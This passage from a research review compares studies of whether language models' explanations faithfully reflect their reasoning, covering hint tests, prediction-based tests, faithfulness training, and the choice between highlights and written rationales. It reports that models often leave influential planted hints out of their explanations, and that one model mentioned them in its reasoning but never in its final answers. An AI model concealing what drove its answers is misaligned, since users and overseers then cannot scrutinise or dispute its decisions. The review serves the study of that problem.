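The overall figure is far higher than in the 2025 study, and so is the rate for DeepSeek-R1 (74.8% against 39%). Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, that the provider may have updated the model, and that the judge accepted more as an acknowledgment. The choice of judge does affect the rates. A second procedure, which first searched for keywords and passed unclear cases to three other models, gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For Qwen3.5-27B it gave 98.9%, while Claude's judgments gave 68.3%. These rates are more useful for comparing hints and models within one study than as measures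 of a fixed property of a model.

The difference between the reasoning and the final answer matters more to ordinary users, who may read only the answer and so may not learn about the hint. In a rough keyword search, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young describes this as models suppressing what they had recognised, but that may be too strong, since a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway.

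### Predicting the model's next answer

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They used a form of simulatability, asking whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do on a similar input.

Suppose a model reads a description of a patient and answers that the patient has heart disease. Another language model, the observer, sees this answer and a description of a second patient who differs in one or two respects, such as age. The observer predicts the first model's answer for the second patient, once without the model's explanation of its first answer and once with it. If the first answer depended on age, a faithful explanation should mention age and improve the prediction.

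Mayne and colleagues measure the improvement in two ways. The simple gain is the observer's accuracy with the explanation minus its accuracy without it. The normalized gain divides this by the largest improvement possible:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the simple gain is six percentage points and the normalized gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30%.

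They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Most pairs came from real records about health, employment and income, and the rest were moral dilemmas. Explanations helped observers for every model, with simple gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points and normalized gains of 11% to 36.5%. For the best models, explanations corrected about a third of the observers' mistakes.

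Any sensible explanation might help an observer, even one from a model that had no access to how the answer was produced. Mayne and colleagues therefore swapped in explanations from other models that had given the same answer. The normalized gains, averaged by model family, were 30.2% to 35.9% for self-explanations and 28.0% to 33.2% for the substitutes. They emphasise that the gains from self-explanations were larger in all five families, which suggests that models have some access to their own decision-making. That seems right, but the advantage is only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, and the substitutes provided about nine-tenths of the benefit.

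The explanation led all five observers to the wrong prediction in roughly 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. In one dilemma, a car will kill four men if it continues and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Moral dilemmas had the lowest normalized gain of any dataset, 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diabetes diagnosis.

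### Why both results can be right

A language model might classify heart patients mainly by age and chest pain and cite those factors in its explanations, which would help an observer predict most of its answers. If the prompt for one patient also said that a professor considers the patient healthy, the model might change its answer and attribute the change to the patient's age. It would then fail the hint test, but its explanations would still be useful for the many patients whose prompts contain no such hint.

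The hint test covers only cases in which a known, planted hint changed the answer, and measures how often the explanation mentions that hint. The prediction test averages over ordinary cases and gives credit for partial information. Explanations can therefore be informative in most cases, and produce a gain of ten percentage points on the prediction test, even if they leave out many influences and rarely mention the planted hints.

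*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that an explanation that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. A short text has to leave out most of what happens in a large network. The paper supports this argument in several ways, mainly with small models.

First, the researchers took reasoning that had failed the hint test and replaced it with three dots. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60%, so the reasoning had affected those answers even though it didn't mention the hint.

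They also sampled many chains of reasoning for each question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, Gemma 3 4B had close to a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. The other two small models stayed below 50%, and extra attempts made little difference for less conspicuous hints. This shows that a model can mention a hint, but a user normally sees only one explanation.

Their most interesting experiment separates two routes by which a hint can affect an answer.

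direct effect = p(question with hint, old reasoning) − p(question, old reasoning)

indirect effect = p(question, new reasoning) − p(question, old reasoning)

Here p is the probability of the hinted answer. The old reasoning is what the model wrote without the hint, and the new reasoning is what it wrote after seeing the hint but without mentioning it. Suppose p is 0.10 with the old reasoning and no hint. Adding the hint but keeping the old reasoning raises p to 0.25, a direct effect of 0.15. Using the new reasoning without the hint raises p from 0.10 to 0.40, an indirect effect of 0.30. In this hypothetical example, most of the hint's influence passes through the reasoning.

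For the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three datasets, so the reasoning had some influence on the models' decisions.

This corrects the hint test, but it is less reassuring than it sounds. Reasoning that carries a hint's influence without mentioning the hint resembles the hotel selector that found "ferry" but passed on "smelled of damp". The text contributes to the answer, but the reader doesn't learn why the model wrote it. If the explanation omits the factor that changed the answer, calling it incomplete doesn't help someone who wants to dispute the decision.

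Mayne and colleagues raise a different objection, that hint tests will stop working as models become harder to mislead. This may be true of the strongest models, but in Young's study hints still changed between 20% and 45% of a model's answers on average.

### Training models to explain themselves faithfully

If models leave out what influenced them, developers could reward them for mentioning it. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026).

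In one example, the researchers ask the model why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and it answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. They then insert a word, so that Jordan "secretly" stayed late. If the answer changes to taking credit, a faithful explanation should mention the secrecy; if the answer stays the same, the explanation should leave it out. The model earns a reward of 1 when its explanation follows this rule and 0 otherwise.

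They measured success by the correlation, across a dataset, between an insertion's influence and whether the model mentioned it, so a model that mentions every insertion, or none, gets no credit. The correlation was near zero before training and reached 0.664 afterwards on the kinds of question used in training, and 0.691 on a dataset the models hadn't trained on.

When Cheah and colleagues trained the models only to say yes or no to whether an insertion would change their answer, the models became good at it, with a correlation above 0.66. But they still failed to mention those influences in their explanations, which suggests that detecting an influence and disclosing it are separate skills.

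The training didn't generalise well to other kinds of influence. After training on random insertions, Llama improved somewhat on hints about the user's opinion, but training on those hints didn't help it with random insertions, and Qwen didn't improve in either direction. A model may therefore have learned to report a certain kind of inserted phrase without disclosing more of its reasons in general.

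Sun and colleagues found a related problem. When they trained models to do better on one test of chain-of-thought faithfulness, the improvement often didn't carry over to other tests. Either the tests measure different things or the models learn to pass the specific test they're trained on, and either way a single high score is hard to interpret.

### Do the tests suit self-explanations?

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that existing faithfulness tests don't suit self-explanations at all. They give three reasons. A language model can answer the same question differently on different runs. It can also change its answer because of something trivial, such as a missing comma, so a change after an edit needn't be due to the edited content. And it may answer from general knowledge when the evidence is missing. For example, models sometimes still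 predict a review's sentiment after every word that expresses it has been removed.

These are good reasons to distrust a test that is run once and deletes a few words. They count less against the test by Mayne and colleagues, which mostly compares real records and leaves no damaged text. Randomness still affects that test, but Mayne and colleagues estimated by how much. For Qwen3 32B, even an observer who always knew the model's most likely answer would reach a normalized gain of only 77.8%. The explanations produced a gain of 35.6%, so randomness accounts for some of the shortfall but not most.

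The third objection partly supports testing. If an explanation attributes an answer to certain words, but the answer stays the same when those words are removed, the explanation may be wrong, as Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves point out. Their broader claim that language models have no access to the processes behind their answers also fits poorly with the small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found for self-explanations.

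Herrewijnen and colleagues would rather judge explanations by whether they help people make decisions. But they accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so judging explanations this way would add to the need for faithfulness tests.

### Has better writing made explanations more faithful?

Larger models write more convincing explanations. Marasović and colleagues found that ratings rose by about 15 points on average between a small version of a model and one with three billion parameters. Faithfulness has improved less consistently with model size.

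In the study by Mayne and colleagues, the six Qwen 3 models improved steadily with size, and Gemma 3 models tended to improve too. The share of highly misleading explanations was 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model and 7.4% for the 32-billion-parameter one. Commercial models showed no clear trend. Gemini 3 Pro's explanations misled all the observers more often than those of the lighter Gemini 3 Flash (7.8% against 5.8%). Mayne and colleagues conclude that size helps up to a modest level of ability but not reliably beyond it.

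In *NeuroFaith*, Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026) compared models' explanations with their internal states. They used questions with a hidden middle step, such as which country the director of the film *Persona* comes from. After the model answered and explained its answer, the researchers checked whether the person named in the explanation, such as Ingmar Bergman, could also be found in the network's internal state while it was processing the question. For correct answers, the match rate rose from 48.4% in Gemma 2 2B to 60.8% in the 9B model and 68.8% in the 27B model. For wrong answers, it didn't rise steadily (57.6%, 55.0% and 60.2%). Finding a name inside the network doesn't prove that the network used it, and even the largest model answered only 22.3% of the questions correctly. Still, the pattern suggests that explanations improved mainly for correct answers, where users need them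 least.

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues compared models' answers with and without a chain of thought, and treated the reasoning as unfaithful if removing it made no difference to the answer. By this measure, faithfulness rose with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then declined. The decline may partly reflect greater ability, because a large model can answer an easy question without writing anything down. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024), a follow-up, takes its title from this possibility.

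In Young's hint test, model size explained only about 7% of the variation in how often models acknowledged the hints that influenced them. Two 32-billion-parameter models, QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, acknowledged 56.3% and 81.0% of these hints, so training probably matters more than size. Newer models may also be improving. DeepSeek's newer model acknowledged 89.9% of hints, compared with 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged more than the older and slightly larger QwQ-32B.

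## Three comparisons from 2026: highlights, source passages and written explanations

Most tests of chain-of-thought compare written explanations with each other or with no explanation. Three studies from 2026 compared written explanations with words, sentences or documents from the input. One measured how well an observer can predict the model, another what people rely on when the model advises them, and the third which explanation people prefer.

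### Predicting a model's answer to another question

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, measured simulatability, as Mayne and colleagues had done for written explanations, but gave the observer several kinds of explanation for the same model's answers.

Hong and Roth studied three small open models: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. Each model read a Wikipedia passage and answered a question about it, or replied "NA" if it found no answer there. The questions came from SQuAD 2.0, which deliberately includes unanswerable ones. The model then answered a second question about the same passage. The observer, GPT-5-mini, which they call a judge, had to predict this second answer with and without an explanation of the first. Their main score is again the simple gain in accuracy, here the rise in the percentage of answers predicted exactly when the explanation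 is added.

The comparison used 1,204 question pairs. When the judge read Llama's chain-of-thought, 332 of its wrong predictions became right and 43 of its right ones became wrong. This net gain of 289 correct predictions raised its accuracy by 24.0 percentage points.

The highlights came from MExGen, an attribution method that alters parts of the passage and measures how the output changes. It ranks the sentences by importance, then the words within the top sentence. Fixed templates turned these rankings into explanations. One read "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", followed by the top sentence, while others gave the top word alone or the top sentence and word together. In another version, GPT-4o-mini rewrote the top sentence and word as one fluent sentence.

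The models being explained also wrote chains of thought and post-hoc explanations of their own.

| Explanation | Average length for Llama | Gain for Llama | Gain for Mistral | Gain for Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 31 words | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Top sentence, quoted | 36 words | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Top sentence and top word, quoted | 45 words | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 26 words | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
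| Top sentence and top word, rewritten | 31 words | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Top word, quoted | 10 words | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

A written explanation ranked first, but a quoted sentence easily beat the other written ones, so whether an explanation was copied or written doesn't account for the ranking. Length explains little either, since Llama's chains of thought and the rewritten highlights were equally long. Oddly, adding the top word to the quoted sentence nearly halved the gain for Llama, although the judge had lost no information. The judge may be quite sensitive to how an explanation is worded.

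Rewriting can remove information, as in the example about who patented a high-pressure compound engine in 1805. The quoted sentence includes both Arthur Woolf's patent and his invention in 1804 of a way to reduce heating and cooling. The rewritten version includes only the patent. That arguably makes it a better explanation of the answer "Arthur Woolf", but the quotation would be more useful for predicting an answer about 1804, and the top word, "Arthur", would be almost useless for either purpose.

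### Information about the model or about the passage?

If dropping a fact about 1804 can worsen an explanation's score, the test may be rewarding information about the passage. Hong and Roth say the judge sees the original input, which includes the passage, but the prompts they print contain only the two questions, the model's first answer and the explanation. A judge without the passage would benefit from any explanation that quoted or summarized it.

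One of their examples fits this suspicion. The follow-up question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, but the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine. Without an explanation, the judge predicted 1890, a strange guess if it had the passage. With a chain-of-thought stating that the passage doesn't mention an Office of Eastern Medicine, it correctly predicted "NA".

The two questions in a pair may also have little to do with each other. In one pair, the first question is what the Islamic State proclaimed itself in 2015, which is unanswerable because the passage gives the year as 2014. The second is what type of group it is. Even a perfect explanation of how the model handled the date wouldn't be enough to predict how it would describe the group.

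Mayne and colleagues warn against follow-up questions that depend on knowledge the explanation doesn't cover. In an example they take from earlier work, a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, and its explanation is that a hummingbird weighs two grams and a pea one gram. To predict whether the model would also answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, an observer needs the model's estimate of a dollar bill's weight. In their own study, observers saw full descriptions of both cases, and the gains were smaller than those from chain-of-thought here.

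Hong and Roth's transfer test gives a better idea of what the judge learned from chain-of-thought. They gave the judge one model's reasoning and had it predict a different model's answers.

| Gain from reasoning by | Predicting Llama | Predicting Mistral | Predicting Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 24.0 | 16.3 | 20.1 |
| Mistral | 19.0 | 18.4 | 21.8 |
| Qwen | 22.8 | 17.4 | 22.3 |

Each model's answers were easiest to predict from its own reasoning, but the advantage was small. The average gain was 21.5 points with a model's own reasoning and 19.6 with another model's, about nine-tenths as much. Mayne and colleagues found roughly the same proportion with swapped explanations.

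Hong and Roth conclude that most of the gain comes from information about the task, and a smaller part from information about the particular model. The reasoning could still be faithful, because three models of similar size may well process a passage in much the same way, and a true account of one would then be nearly true of the others. But a large gain is weak evidence that the reasoning contains information available only to the model that wrote it.

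Hong and Roth also checked whether MExGen's choice of sentence mattered. For Llama, the top sentence gave a gain of 16.9 points and a randomly chosen one only 4.5, so extra text alone doesn't explain the judge's improvement. But the sentence that mattered most for one question may also contain more of the information needed to answer a related one.

The quoted sentence did much worse with a different judge. When DeepSeek-R1 made the predictions for Llama, chain-of-thought still gained 17.9 points, but the quoted sentence gained only 3.9 and the post-hoc explanation 1.6. Hong and Roth also trained a small student model to imitate each larger model's answers, with or without its explanations as extra training material. Chain-of-thought improved the imitation of Llama by 15.3 points and of Mistral by 3.3. Quoted sentences changed the results by a point at most. Post-hoc explanations helped more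 than chain-of-thought for Mistral, improving the imitation by 4.3 points. Chain-of-thought's lead over highlights therefore looks fairly solid, but the lead of quoted sentences over post-hoc explanations does not.

Pointing at something relevant may not be enough to support a prediction. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, reached a similar result with tools that read a network's internal activity. They collected unexpected behaviour from language models and tested what caused it by editing the prompts. In one case, Gemma 3 27B was asked to explain a short program that picks a random number, and it gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the program's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

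An observer model then had to predict whether such edits would change the behaviour. None of the three tools improved its predictions. Their output nearly always described both the edited feature and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. When a language model checked one tool's output, it found an explicitly stated causal link between the two for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Highlighting has the same limitation, since it shows that "Arthur" was important but not what the model did with the word.

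### When people make the predictions

A language model was the judge in all of these tests, and people may learn less from the same explanations. In January, Hong and Roth (2026) had asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions for *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* The questions came from the StrategyQA dataset and require some unstated reasoning, as in "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" The volunteers saw a question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted how GPT-4 would answer an altered question, first without its explanation and then with it.

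The explanations raised accuracy only slightly, from 61.4% to 63.4% (14 more correct predictions out of 700), but they raised average confidence much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Judging by the volunteers' notes, one reason may be that explanations helped when they stated a rule that also covered the new question, but could mislead people with a persuasive detail. One volunteer saw that GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and concluded that it would call police work dangerous.

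In the same study, language models gained far more from explanations than people did. Averaged over the sets of questions, the stronger of the two models used as judges improved by about 15 percentage points and the weaker by about 30. On the questions that people also answered, the judge agreed with their predictions only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance, so a large gain for a judge is a poor guide to what a person would learn.

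Chain-of-thought also had no advantage here, as post-hoc explanations did very slightly better with both judges. StrategyQA questions come without a passage, so models answer from general knowledge. If chain-of-thought did well on SQuAD partly because it gave the judge information from the passage, its lead should shrink on StrategyQA.

### Fact-checking with the evidence one click away

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, studied decisions instead of predictions. They gave 208 people an AI assistant that judged eight claims taken from fact-checking websites. For each claim, participants saw the assistant's verdict and its certainty as a percentage, and could click to open the two documents the verdict was based on. They then chose "Use AI prediction" or "Do more research". The assistant was wrong about half of the claims.

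Only the text beside the verdict differed between groups. One group got an explanation of the verdict. Another got an explanation of the assistant's certainty, which pointed to agreements and conflicts in the evidence. A third got only a sentence repeating the verdict and the percentage. Qwen2.5 14B, an open language model, wrote both kinds of explanation, and the researchers edited them lightly.

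Both kinds also quote the documents, so they combine writing with extraction. One claim was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without producing as much energy as was used to build it. According to the explanation of the verdict, this distorts a quotation. The original was that a badly placed windmill might never produce that much energy, but one on a good site could do so within three years.

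Participants reported using the documents in 67.8% of their decisions, the explanation in 51.8%, the verdict in 41.1% and the certainty score in 31.0%. Their clicks support the reported use of documents, since 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, only 10% to 28% of people followed links to sources. Keeping the documents on the same page probably explains much of the difference.

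Written explanations replaced some of this reading. Of the people who got no explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 57% of those who got an explanation of the verdict and 55% of those who got an explanation of the certainty. Decisions hardly differed between the groups.

| | Verdict explained | Certainty explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
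| Followed wrong advice | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Made the appropriate choice | 68.3% | 69.6% | 68.7% |

The last row follows from the other two. It counts a choice as appropriate if the participant used a correct verdict or declined a wrong one. This is a little harsh on cautious participants, because researching a correct verdict further takes time but isn't exactly an error.

Warren and colleagues found no significant effect of the type of explanation on how often people followed the advice. The study had enough participants to detect a medium-sized effect but could have missed a small one. The seven-point gap between the two kinds of explanation when the advice was wrong would matter in practice if it proved real.

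The researchers find the result somewhat encouraging because fluent explanations had led people to accept wrong advice in earlier studies. They suggest that explanations that quote the evidence make mistakes easier to notice. One participant reported that by reading the explanations "I could spot errors in the AI's logic." This is plausible, but every group could also open the documents. Without a group that had explanations but no documents, the study can't show whether the explanations or the documents kept people from accepting wrong advice.

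The study also had no group that saw only highlights. The documents were the assistant's whole input, not a selection from it. The result therefore supports giving people the source, which a system can do with either kind of rationale.

In pilot sessions, the researchers asked people whether each claim was true. People often concentrated on the documents and paid little attention to the assistant, so the researchers instead asked whether to rely on the assistant and added a limit of five minutes per claim. Someone who just wants to know whether a claim is true may have little use for a rationale when the evidence is short and readily available.

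People given the source documents don't necessarily judge them well. Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources and told participants to treat the evidence as reasonably reliable, but participants still tried to work out where it came from, and some took statistics as a sign of quality. People who trusted the assistant more also tended to use its explanations more (a correlation of 0.26) and the documents less (−0.29), so the people most exposed to a bad explanation were somewhat less likely to check it.

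### Highlighted words or a list of reasons

In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) had people directly compare highlights with written explanations of why a system had labelled a product review as fake or genuine. The highlights coloured individual words in the review according to their importance, while the written explanation was a short list of reasons in plain English. One reason listed for a supposedly fake review was that the reviewer had contradicted themselves by saying they bought the product as a Christmas present for a daughter and as a birthday present for a son, although a parent could have bought it twice.

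The 166 participants, all online shoppers, each compared the two explanations for six reviews. They answered on a scale from −2 (highlights much better) to +2 (written explanation much better). The averages were 1.33 for satisfaction, 1.31 for understandability, 1.22 for trust, 1.20 for help with the decision and 1.04 for persuasiveness. Participants also found the written explanation less mentally demanding, by an average of 0.83, even though it was longer.

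This is a strong preference, but it is fewer than six separate findings. Satisfaction and understandability correlated at about 0.99, and only mental effort was clearly distinct from the rest. The statistical tests also treat the 996 ratings as independent, although they came from 166 people, so the margins of error are too narrow. This hardly affects the conclusion because the averages are so far from zero.

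A more serious problem is that the two kinds of explanation came from different systems. The highlights came from a classifier trained to detect fake reviews, using a method that traces its output back through the network to the input words. The written explanations came from ChatGPT 5.0, which made its own decision about each review and explained that decision rather than the classifier's.

It may not have been a good account of ChatGPT's decision either. Naveed and colleagues had interviewed ten people about how they recognize fake reviews, and the signs people mentioned included excessive detail, a lack of drawbacks and repeated urging to buy. They prompted ChatGPT to reason from signs like these. In a second prompt, they gave it only its first output, without the review, and asked for a "convincing, trustworthy explanation" for a shopper in a hurry. They say they weren't trying to reproduce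 a classifier's internal logic.

This procedure is likely to produce plausible explanations because it collects people's existing beliefs about fake reviews and presents them as the reasons for a verdict. In the questions on understandability, participants even had to judge which explanation made the AI's decision-making more transparent. They couldn't know, because nothing on the screen showed how either system worked.

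The highlights also had two disadvantages. Fake and genuine reviews use much the same words, so single words are poor evidence for either label. Naveed and colleagues acknowledge this and expect highlights to work better for tasks such as sentiment analysis. The published example of a highlighted review is also in lower case with its punctuation removed. The written explanation of the same review refers to awkward punctuation, which readers of the highlighted copy could not have seen.

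ChatGPT had labelled all six reviews correctly, so the study doesn't cover persuasive explanations of wrong labels, which do the most harm. Naveed and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone's decisions improved, and they list this and faithfulness among the study's limits.

Some participants found the written explanations too long, and a few valued highlights for their speed. Several asked for a combination of the two. Highlights don't explain why the marked text is relevant, and one participant wanted "a short note next to the highlights saying why they are relevant".

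### Prediction, reliance and preference

Isolated words did badly in every study that tested them. They gave Hong and Roth's judge no useful information, and Naveed and colleagues' participants found them confusing or arbitrary. Longer extracts did better. A whole sentence helped at least one judge a good deal, and Warren and colleagues' participants used whole documents most. These results are a fair criticism of research on extraction, much of which has scored individual words. But none of the three studies used a task like rating beers, where two highlighted words can be all the evidence a reader needs.

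The results conflict on whether fluent writing helps. Shoppers strongly preferred it, but Hong and Roth's judge gained little from post-hoc explanations and even less from highlights rewritten as smooth prose. In the fact-checking study, people rated explanations of the verdict as more useful than the bare restatement (5.12 against 4.70 out of seven), but their choices were no better. The January volunteers became much more confident but only slightly more accurate. People seem to value written explanations for reasons largely unrelated to how much they learn about the model.

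That preference supports the forecast of a shift towards written rationales if the forecast is about what people will choose to use. It's much weaker evidence that written rationales explain models better.

None of these measures can show which kind of rationale is more faithful. A faithful highlight can get a gain of zero, because knowing that the word "Arthur" mattered for one answer is little help in predicting the next. A chain of thought can get a large gain just because it contains information from the passage that the judge can use, whatever role the chain played in the answer. Warren and colleagues recorded how people responded to explanations, but didn't test whether the quoted passages had produced the assistant's verdicts. Naveed and colleagues compared accounts of two different systems' decisions, so even a perfect measure of faithfulness couldn't have separated the effect of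 an explanation's format from the effect of its source.

A fair test would need one model, a known cause for its decisions and both kinds of rationale for each decision. Researchers could use the invented hotel program that marks down any review containing "ferry". They could collect a highlight and a written explanation for the same verdict, and check whether each identifies "ferry" as the cause. They could then show people the full review with one of the two rationales, and ask them to predict the verdict on a glowing review that also mentions a ferry. People who read a faithful rationale should expect the program to mark the glowing review down, while an unfaithful one such as "the guest complains of damp" would lead them to predict the wrong verdict.

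## Overdose death reports: written answers tied to quoted evidence

In the United States, confirming that someone died of a drug overdose can take months because it depends on an autopsy and toxicology tests. The investigator who goes to the scene usually files a report within days, describing the body, any drugs nearby and what witnesses said. Gupta, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Anchored Overdose Death Prediction from Death Investigation Reports*, built a system that reads this report, predicts whether the death was an overdose and quotes the relevant sentences. Having a prediction before the cause of death is confirmed could help health officials react to a rise in overdoses. An existing rule-based system, SPOT, also uses these reports, but experts have to record each report's main features by hand.

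Gupta and colleagues had 9,263 reports from one jurisdiction, and 64.7% of them concerned overdoses. Experts had defined 18 relevant features, such as a previous overdose, a history of opioid use, or powder at the scene. For about 60% of the reports, they had recorded which features were present, but nobody had marked the sentences that mentioned them.

### How the system chooses its quotations

Language models supplied the missing examples. The whole process has five steps.

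1. Three large language models answer a question about each feature in each report, such as "Is there any mention of a prior overdose?" Their instructions are to reply only with text copied from the report.
2. A majority vote decides which sentences count as evidence for which features.
3. A small model pretrained on medical text learns from these votes to label sentences. It can then label new reports without the large models.
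4. The system quotes every sentence that has at least one label, and an expert can correct the selection.
5. A language model with 8 billion parameters reads the report together with the quotations and answers yes or no.

The small model only labels sentences, so every quotation is word for word and the system doesn't need to check quotations separately. A large model's paraphrase in step 1 may cause a wrong label later, but it can't put new words into a quotation.

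It is harder to check whether a quoted sentence is good evidence, and the system relies on people for this. The three large models agreed only moderately about which sentences were evidence (a kappa of 0.36). Using experts' corrections raised the F1 of the small model's labels from 0.602 to 0.684. Experts removed unsuitable evidence more often than they added missing evidence. For example, the model had cited drugs found at the scene as proof of past drug use, and denials of drug use as evidence of it.

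In another of the paper's checks, covering 5,580 reports and 18 features, none of the three large models found evidence for a feature that the experts had marked as absent. It is hard to believe that the models made no such mistakes, so the comparison may have left them out.

### What the quotations added

Gupta and colleagues compared quotations with scripted statements, which are fixed sentences such as "There is injection equipment reported on-scene." The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for overdoses and for other deaths, so a system can't score well by always answering yes.

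| What the predictor uses | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Report only | 0.766 | 0.811 |
| Quotations only | 0.765 | 0.778 |
| Report and quotations | 0.831 | 0.829 |
| Report and scripted statements | 0.776 | 0.812 |
| Report only, writing the statements along with the answer | 0.768 | 0.779 |

SPOT scored 0.721 on the same test reports. In accuracy, the best version of the new system beat it by 84.9% to 73.6%.

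Quotations helped most where the predictor had done worst without them. They added 6.5 points for Qwen3, about two for Llama and only about one for a DeepSeek model that had already scored 0.82 from the report alone. They may mainly help models find evidence they would otherwise miss in a long report. Gupta and colleagues conclude that quotations alone are not sufficient. The Llama results fit that conclusion, but Qwen3 did as well with the quotations alone as with the full report.

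### Why quote when the models can write?

The predictors are language models that could easily write a paragraph about each death. Gupta and colleagues chose quotation instead because language models invent facts and give different answers on different runs, which is dangerous in this setting. An expert can find a quotation in the report and correct the evidence without starting from scratch.

Quotations also keep details that a summary loses. One report mentioned past drug use, which counted as a feature. The quoted evidence included a witness's statement that the only drug use she knew of was marijuana, when the person was in their teens and twenties. Marijuana doesn't count for this task, and the system correctly answered no. A scripted statement would have mentioned only a history of drug use.

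Gupta and colleagues compared quotations only with scripted statements, so their experiment doesn't show that quotation works better than free writing. Even against scripted statements, the best version with quotations got only about 16 more of the 927 test reports right.

### Extracting first, then writing

Other systems use extracted text to guide a written explanation. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2024) reasoned in *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework* that highlights are easier to make faithful than free text, so highlights could keep a written explanation closer to what the model used. This is the graph method in Sun's thesis.

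Yuan and colleagues first train a network to predict only labels. They use its attention weights to find the most important words, or pairs of words or phrases that connect the two parts of the input. They then build a graph in which each word is a point and lines join the highlighted words. A second network, with an extra layer that passes information along these lines, learns to write both the label and an explanation.

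Their faithfulness test inserts random adjectives into the input. If an adjective changes the label, the explanation should mention it, as in the training by Cheah and colleagues. On e-SNLI, an ordinary T5 model failed this test for 47.7% of the examples whose label changed. With the graph, the failure rate fell to 33.3%. Adding the highlighted phrases to the input as plain text lowered it only to 42.9%, so the graph itself seems to have helped.

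The paper's headline result, a 12.18-point fall in unfaithfulness, is less convincing. It comes from ComVE, a task of spotting which of two statements defies common sense, and the rate is the share of all examples that fail, including those whose label never changed. That rate fell from 70.5% to 58.3%, but among examples whose label changed, it fell only from 91.1% to 87.9%. About ten of the twelve points therefore come from the model changing its answer less often, which makes it more stable but doesn't make its explanations more faithful.

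Another limitation is that the highlights come from the first network, but the answer comes from the second. Even a perfectly faithful highlight would describe only the first network's decision, and the second may have reached the same label in another way.

CLUE, from Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, takes its extracts from the same model that writes the explanation. It explains why a model is unsure about a claim when it has two or three pieces of evidence. The model's uncertainty is the entropy of its probabilities for three labels (supported, refuted and neutral):

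uncertainty = − Σ p × log p

With natural logarithms, probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 give an uncertainty of 0.39. Probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 give 1.08, close to the maximum of 1.10.

CLUE then uses attention weights to find pairs of phrases that the model links across the claim and the evidence. GPT-4o labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. CLUE adds the three most important pairs to the prompt, and the model gives its verdict and explains how these agreements or conflicts affect its certainty. A second version also reduces the model's attention to all other words while it writes the explanation.

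Sun and colleagues ran a similar insertion test, but measured changes in the model's uncertainty instead of its label. With an ordinary prompt, the correlation between a word's effect on uncertainty and whether the explanation mentioned it was slightly negative for all three models on both datasets (−0.03 to −0.13). With the second version of CLUE, it was slightly positive (0.02 to 0.10), which is a consistent improvement but still a weak link. The explanations mentioned at most 44% of the phrase pairs that CLUE supplied.

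The human evaluation is weaker than it looks because two of the three explanations ranked for each claim came from versions of CLUE. The twelve participants ranked one of those two first 68% of the time for overall quality and 73% for helpfulness, but one of them would come first 67% of the time by chance. Participants also slightly preferred the version without attention steering, although the steered version scored higher on faithfulness.

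### Training the parts together

Ghasemi Madani and Minervini (2023), in *REFER*, train the highlighter and the classifier together, so each can adapt to the other. REFER produces a label and a highlight but no written explanation. Its training cost has four parts:

cost = label error + α₁ × comprehensiveness penalty + α₂ × sufficiency penalty + α₃ × disagreement with human highlights

The first two penalties come from ERASER's deletion tests. On e-SNLI, adding the last three terms of the loss raised the F1 for overlap with human highlights from 0.254 to 0.792 and improved both deletion scores. Accuracy hardly changed (90.5% to 90.3%). A combined score for faithfulness, plausibility and accuracy reached 0.96, compared with 0.84 for the best earlier system.

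But REFER trains directly on the same deletion scores used to measure its faithfulness, and Hsia and colleagues showed that such scores can be misleading once they are optimised. REFER's sufficiency was also worse when the label was wrong (0.157) than when it was right (0.049).

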